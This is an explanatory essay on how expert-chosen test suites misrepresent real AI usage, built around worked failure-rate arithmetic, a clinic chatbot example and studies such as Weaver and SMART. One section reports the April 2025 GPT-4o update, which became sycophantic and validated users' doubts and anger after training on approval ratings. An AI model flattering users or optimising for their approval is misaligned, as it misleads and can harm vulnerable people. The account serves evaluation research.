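# How Domain Experts' Assumptions About Use Distort AI Model Evaluation

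## How a choice of tests becomes an assumption about use

Developers evaluate an AI model by giving it a set of inputs and scoring its answers. A *test suite* consists of the inputs and the scoring rules. For a chatbot that helps with legal questions, the suite might contain several hundred questions, each with a list of points that a correct answer must make. Developers use test suites to compare models, decide whether a model is ready for release, and find out what it still gets wrong.

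In specialised fields, engineers rarely write the test suite alone. They get help from *domain experts*, such as physicians or lawyers, who have professional knowledge of the field where the model will be used but may not know how the model works. The experts propose questions, describe good answers and say which failures need fixing. Their judgement also guides *debugging*, in which a team finds a model's failures, changes the model or its instructions, and tests again. People who build evaluations disagree about how far to trust the experts' choice of tests. Some would rely on it, some would give the testers ideas from other sources, and some would sample tests from records of what users have asked.

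No team can test everything. *Zeno* (2023), which presents a software tool for evaluating machine-learning models, notes that a complex field has a practically infinite number of requirements, so engineers work with domain experts and designers to define the ones that matter. Of the 18 practitioners interviewed for the paper, eleven made up their own inputs to probe a model for failures, and ten built test sets to check how common a suspected failure was. For instance, the technical head of a voice-assistant company kept sets of text with common typing errors and ran them before each release.

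The mix of questions in a test suite gives each topic a weight, whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose a hospital's suite has 80 questions about drug doses and 20 about diet, and the model answers 95 of the 100 correctly. Drug doses count four times as much as diet in that score. Unless the model is equally good at both, the 95% score describes what users will experience only if they also ask about drug doses four times as often as about diet.

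The *use-case distribution* is the share of a model's real traffic that each kind of use makes up. The *assumed distribution* is the set of shares that a test suite implies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that a benchmark, a public test suite on which developers compare models, implicitly represents a distribution of data that may differ from a given user's. Counting every test equally still implies a distribution, because uses with more tests count for more. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) observed in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that if people appear in only a few of the pictures in an image test set, mistakes about people will hardly affect the score. An *omitted use*, one that occurs in reality but has no test, has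 an assumed share of zero.

### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

How much the assumed distribution matters depends on the purpose of the tests. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguished two aims of software testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. In debug testing, the tester looks for defects so that programmers can remove them. In operational testing, the tester wants to know how often the program will fail in use, so draws inputs from the distribution it will encounter there.

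Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the distinction to language models and compares it to the difference between a driving lesson and a driving test. An instructor makes the pupil repeat difficult manoeuvres because that is where practice helps, whereas an examiner follows a set protocol that resembles ordinary driving. The number of mistakes in a lesson spent on hill starts is therefore not a sensible basis for estimating the pupil's chance of an accident.

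Counting faults does not give a failure rate either. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Fault finding can still be the better way to improve a program, and Frankl and colleagues worked out when. In their simplest case a program has one fault, every failure gets noticed, and one failure in testing is enough for a complete fix. Let r be the chance that a random input from real use triggers the fault, and d the chance that one of the tester's own inputs does. After T tests, the expected failure rate that remains is:

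Debug testing: r(1 − d)^T

Operational testing: r(1 − r)^T

For the same number of tests, debug testing does better exactly when d is larger than r. If a fault affects 2% of real traffic, a tester who runs 100 randomly sampled real inputs has an 87% chance of finding it. An expert who suspects the fault and writes inputs that trigger it one time in five has an almost 99% chance with only 20 tests. But if the expert never thinks of the use in which the fault occurs, d is zero, and the expected failure rate stays at r however large T becomes.

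Teams go wrong when they read the results of fault finding as a failure rate. Frankl and colleagues warned that if testers select inputs in any way other than by sampling from real use, the failure rate in testing bears "no necessary relation" to the rate in operation. Zhao describes a remedy in which testers can deliberately test failure-prone cases more often than they occur in real use, then scale each result back to its real frequency. To do that, they need to know the real frequencies and have at least some results for every kind of use.

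### The operational profile

The practice of matching tests to expected use comes from software reliability engineering, the study of how often programs fail. Its central tool is the *operational profile*, a list of the things users do with a system and the probability of each. Its main advocate was John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traced the concept to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues. They wanted tests to be as realistic as possible so that reliability measurements would reflect real use. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) also made the practical argument that if a deadline cuts testing short, the operations people use most will already have been tested the most.

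*How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives a worked profile for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from an actual AT&T project. Fax calls made up 15% of all operations, so testers gave them 15% of the test cases. Recovery from a hardware failure had a probability of 0.000001, so a suite strictly proportional to use would almost never test it. Musa therefore had testers consider how critical an operation is as well as how common.

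The same paper ranks software teams on five levels of maturity. Teams on the lowest level have no profile and divide their tests equally among all functions except the critical ones. An equal split is also an assumption about use. Across Fone Follower's eleven operations, it would have given adding a subscriber, which accounted for one operation in 2,000, as many tests as forwarding a fax. Teams on the next three levels estimate the profile, and only teams on the highest level base it on field data. So a written profile can also be a guess, but other people can see it and argue with it.

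Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, where the tasks come from a stated operational profile. In their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Zhao reports that changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the inferred reliability. By a simple weighted average, someone whose questions resemble the easier set nine times out of ten would get about 87% correct answers, and someone with the opposite mix would get about 59%. The profiles in the experiment were illustrative, and nobody had measured how often real users ask either kind of question.

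### Two sources of error

The relation between a suite's result and the truth is arithmetic. Let p(u) be the real share of a use u, q(u) its assumed share, and f(u) the model's failure rate on it. Σ means the sum over all uses.

True failure rate = Σ p(u) f(u)

Suite's estimate = Σ q(u) f(u)

The formula for the true rate is the one Frankl and colleagues give, except that it adds up kinds of use, while theirs adds up single inputs, each of which either fails or does not. Both formulas count every failure as one, however much harm it does.

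To see where the two rates part, split the traffic into uses that have tests and uses that have none. Let m be the *omitted share*, the fraction of real traffic made up of omitted uses. Let R_covered be the failure rate in the traffic that the suite covers and R_omitted the failure rate in the rest, both under the real shares. The true rate is (1 − m) R_covered + m R_omitted, which is the same as R_covered + m (R_omitted − R_covered). Subtracting the suite's estimate gives the gap:

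True rate − suite's estimate = [R_covered − Σ q(u) f(u)] + m (R_omitted − R_covered)

The part in square brackets is the *weighting error*, which arises when the suite doesn't weight the tested uses in proportion to their real traffic. The rest is the error from omission, which is the share of traffic without tests multiplied by how much more often the model fails there. A measure of the distance between two distributions can't give the size of this gap by itself, because the gap also depends on the failure rates.

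Survey researchers have long known the omission error as non-coverage bias, the term Lepkowski uses in *Non-observation error in household surveys in developing countries*. It arises when a survey draws its sample from an incomplete list of households. The bias equals the missing share of the population times the difference between the average for people on the list and the average for people not on it. (Lepkowski subtracts in the opposite order, so the sign flips.) He adds that in most surveys neither factor is known.

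Omission can also make a model look worse than it is. Experts who focus on hard cases may leave out a large volume of easy requests, such as questions about opening hours, which makes R_omitted lower than R_covered.

The arithmetic is correct only if the model fails equally often at a given use in the tests and in reality. Otherwise, a suite can have the right uses in the right proportions and still give the wrong failure rate. For example, a physician may write "intermittent epigastric pain" where a patient types "my stomach hurts on and off", and the model may handle one better than the other. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older open model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

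### A clinic chatbot

An invented example shows how the two errors compare. A clinic runs a chatbot for its patients, and its physicians write 500 tests for it. They expect patients to ask about symptoms and medication, so they write 350 tests on the first and 150 on the second. They don't anticipate that patients will also paste in their lab results and ask what they mean, or that some will write in the middle of a personal crisis.

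| Kind of use | Real share | Assumed share | Failure rate | Failures in 1,000 real conversations | Failures in the 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom questions | 40% | 70% | 2% | 8 | 7 |
| Medication questions | 20% | 30% | 4% | 8 | 6 |
| Reading lab results | 30% | 0% | 15% | 45 | no tests |
| Personal crises | 10% | 0% | 20% | 20 | no tests |
| All uses | 100% | 100% | | 81 | 13 |

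The chatbot fails 13 of the 500 tests, or 2.6%. In real use it fails in 81 of 1,000 conversations, or 8.1%, about three times as often. This gap can exist even if every test is excellent and every score is correct.

The gap is 5.5 percentage points. Of every 1,000 real conversations, 600 are symptom or medication questions, and these produce 16 failures, so R_covered is 2.67%. The weighting error is the difference between 2.67% and 2.6%, less than 0.1 points. The other 400 conversations are omitted uses and produce 65 failures, so R_omitted is 16.25%. Omitting this 40% of traffic accounts for 0.4 × (16.25 − 2.67), or about 5.4 points, nearly the whole gap.

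Weighting matters little here because the physicians' ratio of symptom to medication questions (seven to three) was close to the real one (two to one), and because the chatbot fails at similar rates on both. If the failure rates were as far apart as GPT-4o's on the two reading tests, a wrong mix alone could seriously distort the evaluation.

Adding a few tests can turn omission error into weighting error without making the suite's failure rate much more accurate. *Coverage* is the fraction of real traffic whose kind of use has at least one test, and for the clinic it is 60%. If the physicians added five tests about lab results and five about crises, coverage would rise to 100% and the error from omission would drop to zero. But the suite's expected failure rate would rise only from 2.6% to 2.9%, because ten tests in 510 carry almost no weight. The missing 5.2 points would now count as weighting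 error. The clinic would still be better off, because reweighting requires results for each use. It would have some evidence, however thin, about how the chatbot handles lab results, and could weight that evidence properly if it knew each use's real share of traffic.

Coverage also depends on how one divides uses into kinds. If the clinic counted lab results as medication questions, its coverage would be 90% without any new tests.

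More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the error. With 500 tests, the usual 95% confidence interval around the suite's result runs from about 1.2% to 4.0%. With 50,000 tests in the same proportions, it would shrink to between 2.5% and 2.7%. The true rate of 8.1% lies outside both intervals, and the larger suite would only make the clinic more confident in the wrong number. Weisstein explains in *Undercoverage* that when a survey's sampling list leaves out part of the population, a larger sample from the same list does not remove the bias.

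Even if the clinic had run enough tests to know the exact failure rates for symptom and medication questions, and knew how much of the real traffic each makes up, it could conclude only that the chatbot's overall failure rate is between 1.6% and 41.6%. Failures on those questions would make up 1.6% of all conversations, but the tests contain no information about the other 40% of traffic. The overall rate would be 1.6% if the chatbot never failed there and 41.6% if it always did.

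Economists use the same reasoning for data with missing outcomes. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) credits Manski with the general result in 1989. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the lowest possible average is the average of the observed cases times their share of the population, and the highest is that figure plus the missing share. The width of the range therefore equals the probability that an outcome is missing, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) puts it. The number of observed cases does not affect the width, so adding more tests about symptoms and medication would not narrow the clinic's 40-point range.

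The extremes are not realistic. Nobody expects a chatbot to get every lab result wrong, and a clinic may have good reasons to rule out the upper part of the range, such as experience with similar models, but those reasons have to come from outside the test suite. Reading the suite's 2.6% as the failure rate for all conversations also requires an outside assumption, that the chatbot fails about as often at the omitted uses as at the tested ones. In the clinic, that is wrong by a factor of six. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that such an assumption yields a single number but may make the result much less credible.

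Testing an omitted use narrows the range. If the clinic found that the chatbot misreads 15% of lab results, the true rate would have to lie between 6.1% and 16.1%, a spread of 10 points instead of 40. But to run that test, someone at the clinic would first have to learn that patients were pasting in their lab results.

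## The case for tests chosen by experts

People who would leave the choice of tests to domain experts can accept all of this arithmetic, and grant that the clinic's physicians overlooked two uses, but still object that a failure rate is a poor summary of what can go wrong. Someone has to recognise wrong answers and know which of them endanger patients. Before launch, the clinic also has no records of what patients ask.

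### Recognising a wrong answer

Lay users are often poor judges of specialist answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI-written medical answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. In *But it sounded confident*, participants were sceptical of some of a chatbot's inaccurate medical advice, but many agreed with other advice that was just as wrong.

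Physicians can do better at spotting factual errors. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 consecutive questions that health professionals and students had sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School, and put each one to ChatGPT. Three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience compared the chatbot's answers with the centre's own, without knowing which was which. All three, even the one with a single year of experience, found factual errors more often in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot was a 2023 version, so the study doesn't show how often current models err.

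Law has the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models taking a Polish legal qualifying exam cited statutes that do not exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points. These errors could give readers without legal training a "false sense of legal correctness".

Unnoticed failures weaken the case for sampling real use. If users notice a fraction g of failures, r in the formula for operational testing becomes rg. With 100 sampled inputs, the chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of real traffic drops from 87% to 18% if users notice one failure in ten.

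Experts also miss errors. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged a system that answers questions about research papers. One used knowledge of the field to catch a contradiction, in which the system treated two mutually exclusive states as if both could hold. But only one of the ten set out to check whether the system's citations were correct, and others found wrong ones by accident.

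These findings are a good reason to have experts score the answers. They don't show who should choose the questions, because a physician can score a recorded conversation as well as an invented one. The argument for also letting experts choose the questions starts from the harm failures cause.

### Rare failures that do serious harm

Frankl and colleagues left the consequences of failure out of their model, though they noted that these can vary greatly from one bug to another. Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, had already put them in, by measuring a program's unreliability as the expected cost of its failures in real use. If s(u) is the severity of a failure at use u, the formula becomes:

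Expected harm per conversation = Σ p(u) f(u) s(u)

Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's traffic comes from people in crisis. The chatbot fails them 10% of the time and fails at everything else 2% of the time. Each failure with a person in crisis does 1,000 times as much harm as any other failure.

| Kind of use | Real share | Failure rate | Severity | p × f × s | Share of failures | Share of expected harm |
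|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages | 0.5% | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 96% |
| Everything else | 99.5% | 2% | 1 | 0.0199 | 97.5% | 4% |

A team that looked only at the failure rate would work on the wrong problem. It could cut the overall rate from about 2% to 1% by halving the failures in ordinary conversations, but that would reduce expected harm by only 2%. Halving the failures in crisis conversations would reduce expected harm by almost half, while barely changing the failure rate.

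Randomly sampling real conversations is a slow way to discover this. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five crisis messages, and the chatbot would have a 61% chance of handling all of them acceptably. An expert who knows the danger can write 200 crisis messages and expect to see 20 failures. The team would need to sample about 40,000 conversations to collect that many crisis messages.

Gutjahr also worked out which mix of tests gives the most precise unbiased estimate of expected harm. The method, importance sampling, is the same over-testing and rescaling that Zhao describes for language models. The best mix tests each kind of use in proportion to p(u)s(u)√f(u), so in the example about 92% of the tests should be crisis messages. A suite can therefore differ greatly from real traffic and still be the right one for estimating harm. The tester has to guess f(u) in advance, but a bad guess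 only makes the estimate less precise. An error in p(u) biases the estimate, so experts who take severity into account still need to know how people use the model.

Severity ratings are also hard to get right. Experts are the obvious people to supply them, and in *MedFailBench* (2026), a set of medical safety tests, a clinician rated each of the 44 cases from 1 to 5 and gave 23 of them the top rating. Such a scale ranks failures, but a 5 need not be five times as bad as a 1. Using 5 and 1 in the formula instead of 1,000 and 1 would cut the crisis messages' share of expected harm from 96% to 11%. Crisis messages account for more than half of the expected harm only if a crisis failure is at least 40 times as bad as an ordinary one.

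Most safety tests do not attempt this weighting. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for them.

Yu and colleagues propose correcting for frequency by multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common those requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, self-harm then accounts for about one failure per 100,000 requests and hate speech for about seven. Self-harm is the lowest of the four categories they list, so a team that went by frequency alone would fix it last, an order few clinicians would agree with.

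An omission also matters more when the omitted use is dangerous. If the experts forgot about crisis messages, their suite would still cover 99.5% of traffic but would miss the source of 96% of the harm. The case for expert choice therefore depends on experts remembering the dangerous uses even when they forget common ones. That is plausible for dangers their profession trains them to look for, such as suicide risk or drug interactions, but less plausible for dangers that arise from how people use a chatbot.

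### Testing before there are users

A team that has not launched its product has no conversations to sample, but it can work out from professional knowledge what must not go wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a way to do this, drawing partly on experience with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. The framework sorts failures into six categories:

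- factual errors and omissions
- harmful or out-of-scope advice
- privacy and security failures
- bias
- instability when the model or its documents change
- adversarial misuse

Each category has its own kinds of test. For factual errors, experts compile a "golden set" of representative questions with reference answers or facts that a correct answer must contain. For example, an answer about when a trial participant should come in for a visit must give the correct range. For out-of-scope advice, testers write prompts that ask for things the assistant must refuse, such as a diagnosis. Testers don't need usage records to know that a documentation assistant should not recommend treatment.

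Zhou would test features most extensively where the consequences are most serious, such as when they influence clinical work or handle sensitive data. A feature that only rephrases documentation could start with a lighter test suite. Zhou expects the supply of experts to become a bottleneck, and suggests turning each review session into several lasting test cases. Zhou also wants teams to monitor the kinds of questions users ask after launch, so the framework does not rely on experts alone. Nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations, so its effect on real failures is unknown.

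Rare and dangerous uses call for expert tests even when a product has millions of users. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped define what makes a reply safe for a user who shows signs of psychosis. The team measured how closely human raters agreed on these criteria and then tried to automate the scoring. If a developer waited for enough of these conversations to appear in its usage records, real users would encounter the failures first.

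### How a large expert benchmark gets its tasks

ByteDance's research group Seed built one of the larger collections of expert tests. *Xpertbench* (2026) contains 1,346 tasks from seven fields, including finance, law, education and healthcare. More than 1,000 experts contributed, each with at least three years of professional experience. They had to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task, and their training stressed the difference between exam questions and real professional work. In one finance task, the model must act as a senior analyst at a credit rating agency and compare the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

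To keep the tasks varied, the organisers let each expert submit at most three prompts, each with a reference answer. An internal panel of experts then selected prompts that were hard for current models and had clear criteria for success. The panel also required the prompts to represent "typical and high-frequency tasks" in the profession.

Language models drafted a scoring checklist for each task. Experts then revised it and gave each item a weight from 1 to 10. A model's score is the weight of the items it satisfies divided by the total weight. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the April 2026 paper, scored 66.2% on a subset of 245 tasks.

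The limit of three prompts prevents one person's habits from dominating the benchmark, but it can't reveal a use that the whole profession overlooks. The filter for frequent tasks is a sensible attempt to make the assumed distribution realistic, but the panel relied on its own judgement of what is frequent, and the paper mentions no usage records. The panel also considered how often a task comes up in professional work, whereas a model's users may include patients, clients and students with quite different requests.

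Requiring difficult tasks has the opposite effect, because it removes common tasks that models already do well. The number of tasks per field, such as 329 for education and 75 for healthcare, is another assumption about use. None of this is a flaw in a test of demanding professional work, but the score does not measure how well a model handles the requests it receives.

### When expert data runs short

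Smaller teams cannot recruit a thousand experts. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study, in the summer of 2025, of a three-person team at a US university that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. Its domain experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre, who gave such advice every day.

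The team first wanted to record real consultations, which would have supplied realistic questions and expert answers. It dropped the plan because recording required consent and might have changed the conversations or damaged the instructors' trust. It then staged sessions between consultants and four participants. The transcripts were full of filler and needed heavy editing, and people did not talk to a consultant the way they type to a chatbot.

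The developers then built a simulator, a chatbot that played an instructor asking for advice. Eighteen experts wrote replies to it, producing more than 130 dialogues. The team found these useful for evaluation, but too few and too similar for training the model, so it generated synthetic dialogues in the same style until it had 1,000. The team didn't have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and looked only at the output of the model trained on them.

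The developers worked out the scoring in a similar way. They wrote a first set of criteria, found it too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops in which pairs of experts revised it. They then asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations, but the work was too tedious. The developers took over the rating, confident that they now knew how the experts would apply the criteria. They also used another language model to score conversations.

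The experts' knowledge clearly improved the criteria, but the simulator had supplied the questions, and the experts gave only some of the ratings. One expert could manage only two or three dialogues at a time because the problems kept repeating, and looked for "more interesting or different" ones to stay engaged. This is understandable, but it shifts the mix of questions towards what interests an expert. Without recordings, the team could not check this mix against what instructors ask at the centre.

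This was one team at one university, and other teams may have better access to experts. Still, its experience shows that an evaluation "with domain experts" may contain much less expert judgement than readers would expect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of expert judgement conflicting with usage data comes from OpenAI. On April 24, 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, reports that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic and not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

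The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before release. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for abilities such as maths and coding as well as for chat and personality. Separate safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but also included high-stakes questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Internal experts also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls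 "vibe checks". These testers were experienced model designers rather than domain experts such as psychiatrists, but they similarly used trained judgement to catch what formal tests miss.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to release the update rather than hold it back over a subjective impression. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company now calls the release "the wrong call" and says it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

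The episode is strong evidence against letting usage signals overrule experts. The A/B test involved real people making their own requests, so its mix of uses was probably closer to p(u) than any mix an expert could invent. It still failed because it measured whether users liked the answers instead of measuring f(u), and people often like flattery.

Press reports suggest a sharper conflict. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a version known internally as HH. Users in the A/B test preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises the investigation as saying that the team found HH too sycophantic. OpenAI, however, says that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy,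 because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. If The Decoder's summary is right, the experts had identified the fault itself and the company overruled them.

OpenAI's account is less favorable to the experts. They sensed that something was wrong but did not identify it, and a vague impression is hard to weigh against good test results. We also can't tell from a single episode how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine.

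OpenAI's staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Yet none of the evaluations it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI says people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Flattery does little harm in a reply about a spreadsheet, but it can do great harm to someone considering a rash decision. Personal advice therefore deserved more weight, both because it was becoming more common and because the potential harm was severe, but neither the developers nor the expert testers had adjusted for it.

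OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that work with more than 170 outside mental health experts helped reduce undesirable responses by 65–80%. OpenAI built new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. By then OpenAI already knew that people were bringing such problems to ChatGPT, so the experts did not have to discover this use.

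## The case for giving testers ideas beyond their own

Unlike OpenAI, the clinic's physicians had no sign from users that their tests left anything out. If asked for another 500 tests, they would probably write more questions about symptoms and medication, because their assumptions about what patients want would not have changed. Some people who build evaluations would therefore still have experts choose the final tests and judge the answers, but would get some of the candidate tests from other sources, such as a language model or the system's users.

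Even evaluations that depend heavily on experts may follow this view. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test set that mixes expert questions with real and synthetic ones, on the grounds that a set "built entirely from polished expert questions" will miss important failures.

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, trace the problem to how people search for failures. Earlier tools helped testers write test cases but rarely helped them decide what to test. Testers who find a failure tend to look for similar ones, so they test one small area thoroughly and neglect the rest. For instance, someone testing a filter for toxic comments may try racist remarks and then paraphrases of them, without thinking of misinformation as a way to spread toxicity.

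### From a seed concept to a list of candidates

Yang and colleagues built a tool called Weaver to widen the search. The tester enters a *seed concept*, a short phrase that describes the task, such as "online toxicity". Weaver then sends a language model one request about it for each of 25 relations from ConceptNet, a database of how everyday concepts are connected. For example, it requests types of online toxicity, its causes, the motives behind it and the people who do it. Weaver repeats the requests for the concepts that come back, and after two rounds it has about 500 concepts.

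Few testers would read 500 suggestions, so Weaver begins with ten. It treats the concepts as points in a network, G, with a line between every pair. Each line has a weight, which is the distance in meaning between the two concepts. Each point also has a weight for relevance, which depends on how readily a small language model, GPT-2, predicts a sentence saying that the concept often occurs in the context of the original one. Weaver looks for the group G′ of k concepts that makes this sum as large as possible:

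arg max over G′ ⊂ G with |G′| = k of: w_E(G′) + α · w_V(G′)

The first term, w_E, adds up the distances between the chosen concepts and so rewards diversity. The second, w_V, adds up their relevance, and the positive number α sets how much relevance counts. Comparing every possible group would take too long, so Weaver approximates the answer by repeatedly removing the concept with the lowest weight until ten remain.

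Suppose the clinic used this formula to pick two of four concepts. In this invented example, painkiller doses and antibiotic doses each have a relevance of 0.9, reading lab results has 0.7, and parking has 0.2. Antibiotic doses are as far from each of the other two concepts as painkiller doses are.

| Pair | Distance | Total relevance | Sum if α = 0.1 | Sum if α = 1 | Sum if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
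| Painkiller doses, antibiotic doses | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.28 | 1.9 | **5.5** |
| Painkiller doses, lab results | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.76 | **2.2** | 5.4 |
| Painkiller doses, parking | 0.9 | 1.1 | **1.01** | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Lab results, parking | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

With a high α, the clinic gets suggestions for two kinds of dose question, which its physicians would have thought of anyway. With a low α, it gets suggestions about parking. Only the middle setting produces suggestions about lab results. The formula includes neither the real share of a use, p(u), nor its severity, s(u), so the physicians can learn from a suggestion that they omitted a use, but not how common or dangerous that use is.

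The tester then chooses which concepts to test, and can expand, edit or delete suggestions or add others. For each chosen concept, an older tool called AdaTest uses a language model to propose test inputs. The tester judges whether the answers are right.

The seed also contains an assumption about use. In one of the paper's two case studies, a practitioner was building a programming plug-in that explains unfamiliar code. The seed "challenges for summarizing a code script" produced generic suggestions, which became much more helpful once the practitioner specified novice programmers and data-visualisation code. If most of the plug-in's users had been experienced engineers, those suggestions would have been based on the wrong users.

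### Broader searches with the same number of failures

Yang and colleagues tested Weaver with 20 graduate students, most of whom had worked on machine learning for more than three years. The students looked for mistakes that the ChatGPT of the time made in stance detection, deciding whether a sentence is for, against or neutral towards something. Each student did two tasks, one about feminism and one about climate change, and used Weaver for only one of them. The researchers varied the order and which topic was paired with Weaver. In each task, students spent 25 minutes testing and five minutes choosing concepts worth testing in future.

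The students identified 57.6% more concepts with Weaver. To check whether these were variations on a few themes, the researchers grouped all the students' concepts by meaning into 41 clusters for feminism and 46 for climate change. For example, "rising sea level" should be close to "sea surface temperature increase" but far from "waste management". Students reached 47.7% more clusters with Weaver. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already found, and the gap widened as they went on.

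The students without Weaver still had AdaTest's suggestions, so they had enough test inputs. A model that proposes more tests of the tester's current idea evidently does little to get the tester to consider a different one.

However, the broader search did not turn up more failures, as students found about 11 failing tests with or without help. Yang and colleagues expect that in longer sessions the unaided testers would run out of concepts while the others kept finding bugs, but they did not test this. Equal counts could also hide a difference in value, since 11 failures from one cluster may all have the same cause. The study did not measure how many distinct faults the students found.

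Weaver also made students neglect some concepts. Students using the tool explored violence much more, but rarely explored science and engineering, which unaided students did consider. Yang and colleagues think the suggestions may have anchored them. A team that relied entirely on such a list could therefore correct some omissions while introducing others.

The researchers did not choose the students for their knowledge of feminism or climate change, so the study can't show whether domain experts would gain more or less from Weaver. Experts might gain less because they can already name more concepts, or more because their habits are more fixed.

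Yang and colleagues also report that Weaver's lists had a recall of 91%. To calculate this, they counted how many of the concepts that people had already identified for four tasks, an average of 144 per task, also appeared in Weaver's lists. For the two stance-detection tasks, these were the concepts that the 20 students had named without the tool. Recall doesn't measure coverage, because a use that nobody named could not lower the score. If the language model had exactly the same blind spots as the students, its recall would be 100%. Measuring coverage would require knowing how much real traffic each concept accounts for.

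The concepts Weaver missed were often very specific or combined two ideas, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. Dangerous uses can also combine two ideas. A list that contains "lab results" and "personal crisis" may not prompt anyone to test a message from a patient in despair over a frightening result they have just read.

### Adding knowledge from data, users and communities

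A language model's suggestions are guesses, but a team can sometimes check them against data. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. The usual automated approach searches the table for subgroups in which the model does badly. But testing 1,000 subgroups at the standard 5% significance level will flag about 50 by chance, and a stricter threshold will miss some real failures.

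The SMART system has a language model read a description of the task and the data and propose a few likely failures. SMART then turns each proposal into a filter on the data and tests it statistically. For one healthcare dataset, two of the proposals were that predictions would be worse for elderly patients and for patients with several illnesses. The data supported the first, with a difference in accuracy of 19 percentage points for patients aged 72 or over, but not the second, where the difference was under 3 points.

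The language model supplies the knowledge SMART adds, but the data check was also essential. In a test on prostate cancer records with a simple prediction model, accuracy in SMART's top subgroup differed from accuracy in the rest by 37 points. The difference was 26 points for the best method that used data alone and 17 for SMART without the data check. The combination worked better than either part, at least for tables with meaningful column names. SMART can't check guesses about people or uses missing from the data, and it does not yet work on free text such as chatbot conversations.

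Users can supply ideas that neither the developers nor a model would produce. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) collected 163 short explanations of why a model had failed to tell whether someone in a photo was wearing glasses. They then built Deblinder, a tool that groups such reports by meaning, and gave it to ten AI practitioners. Seven suspected a problem with thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected dark or tinted lenses.

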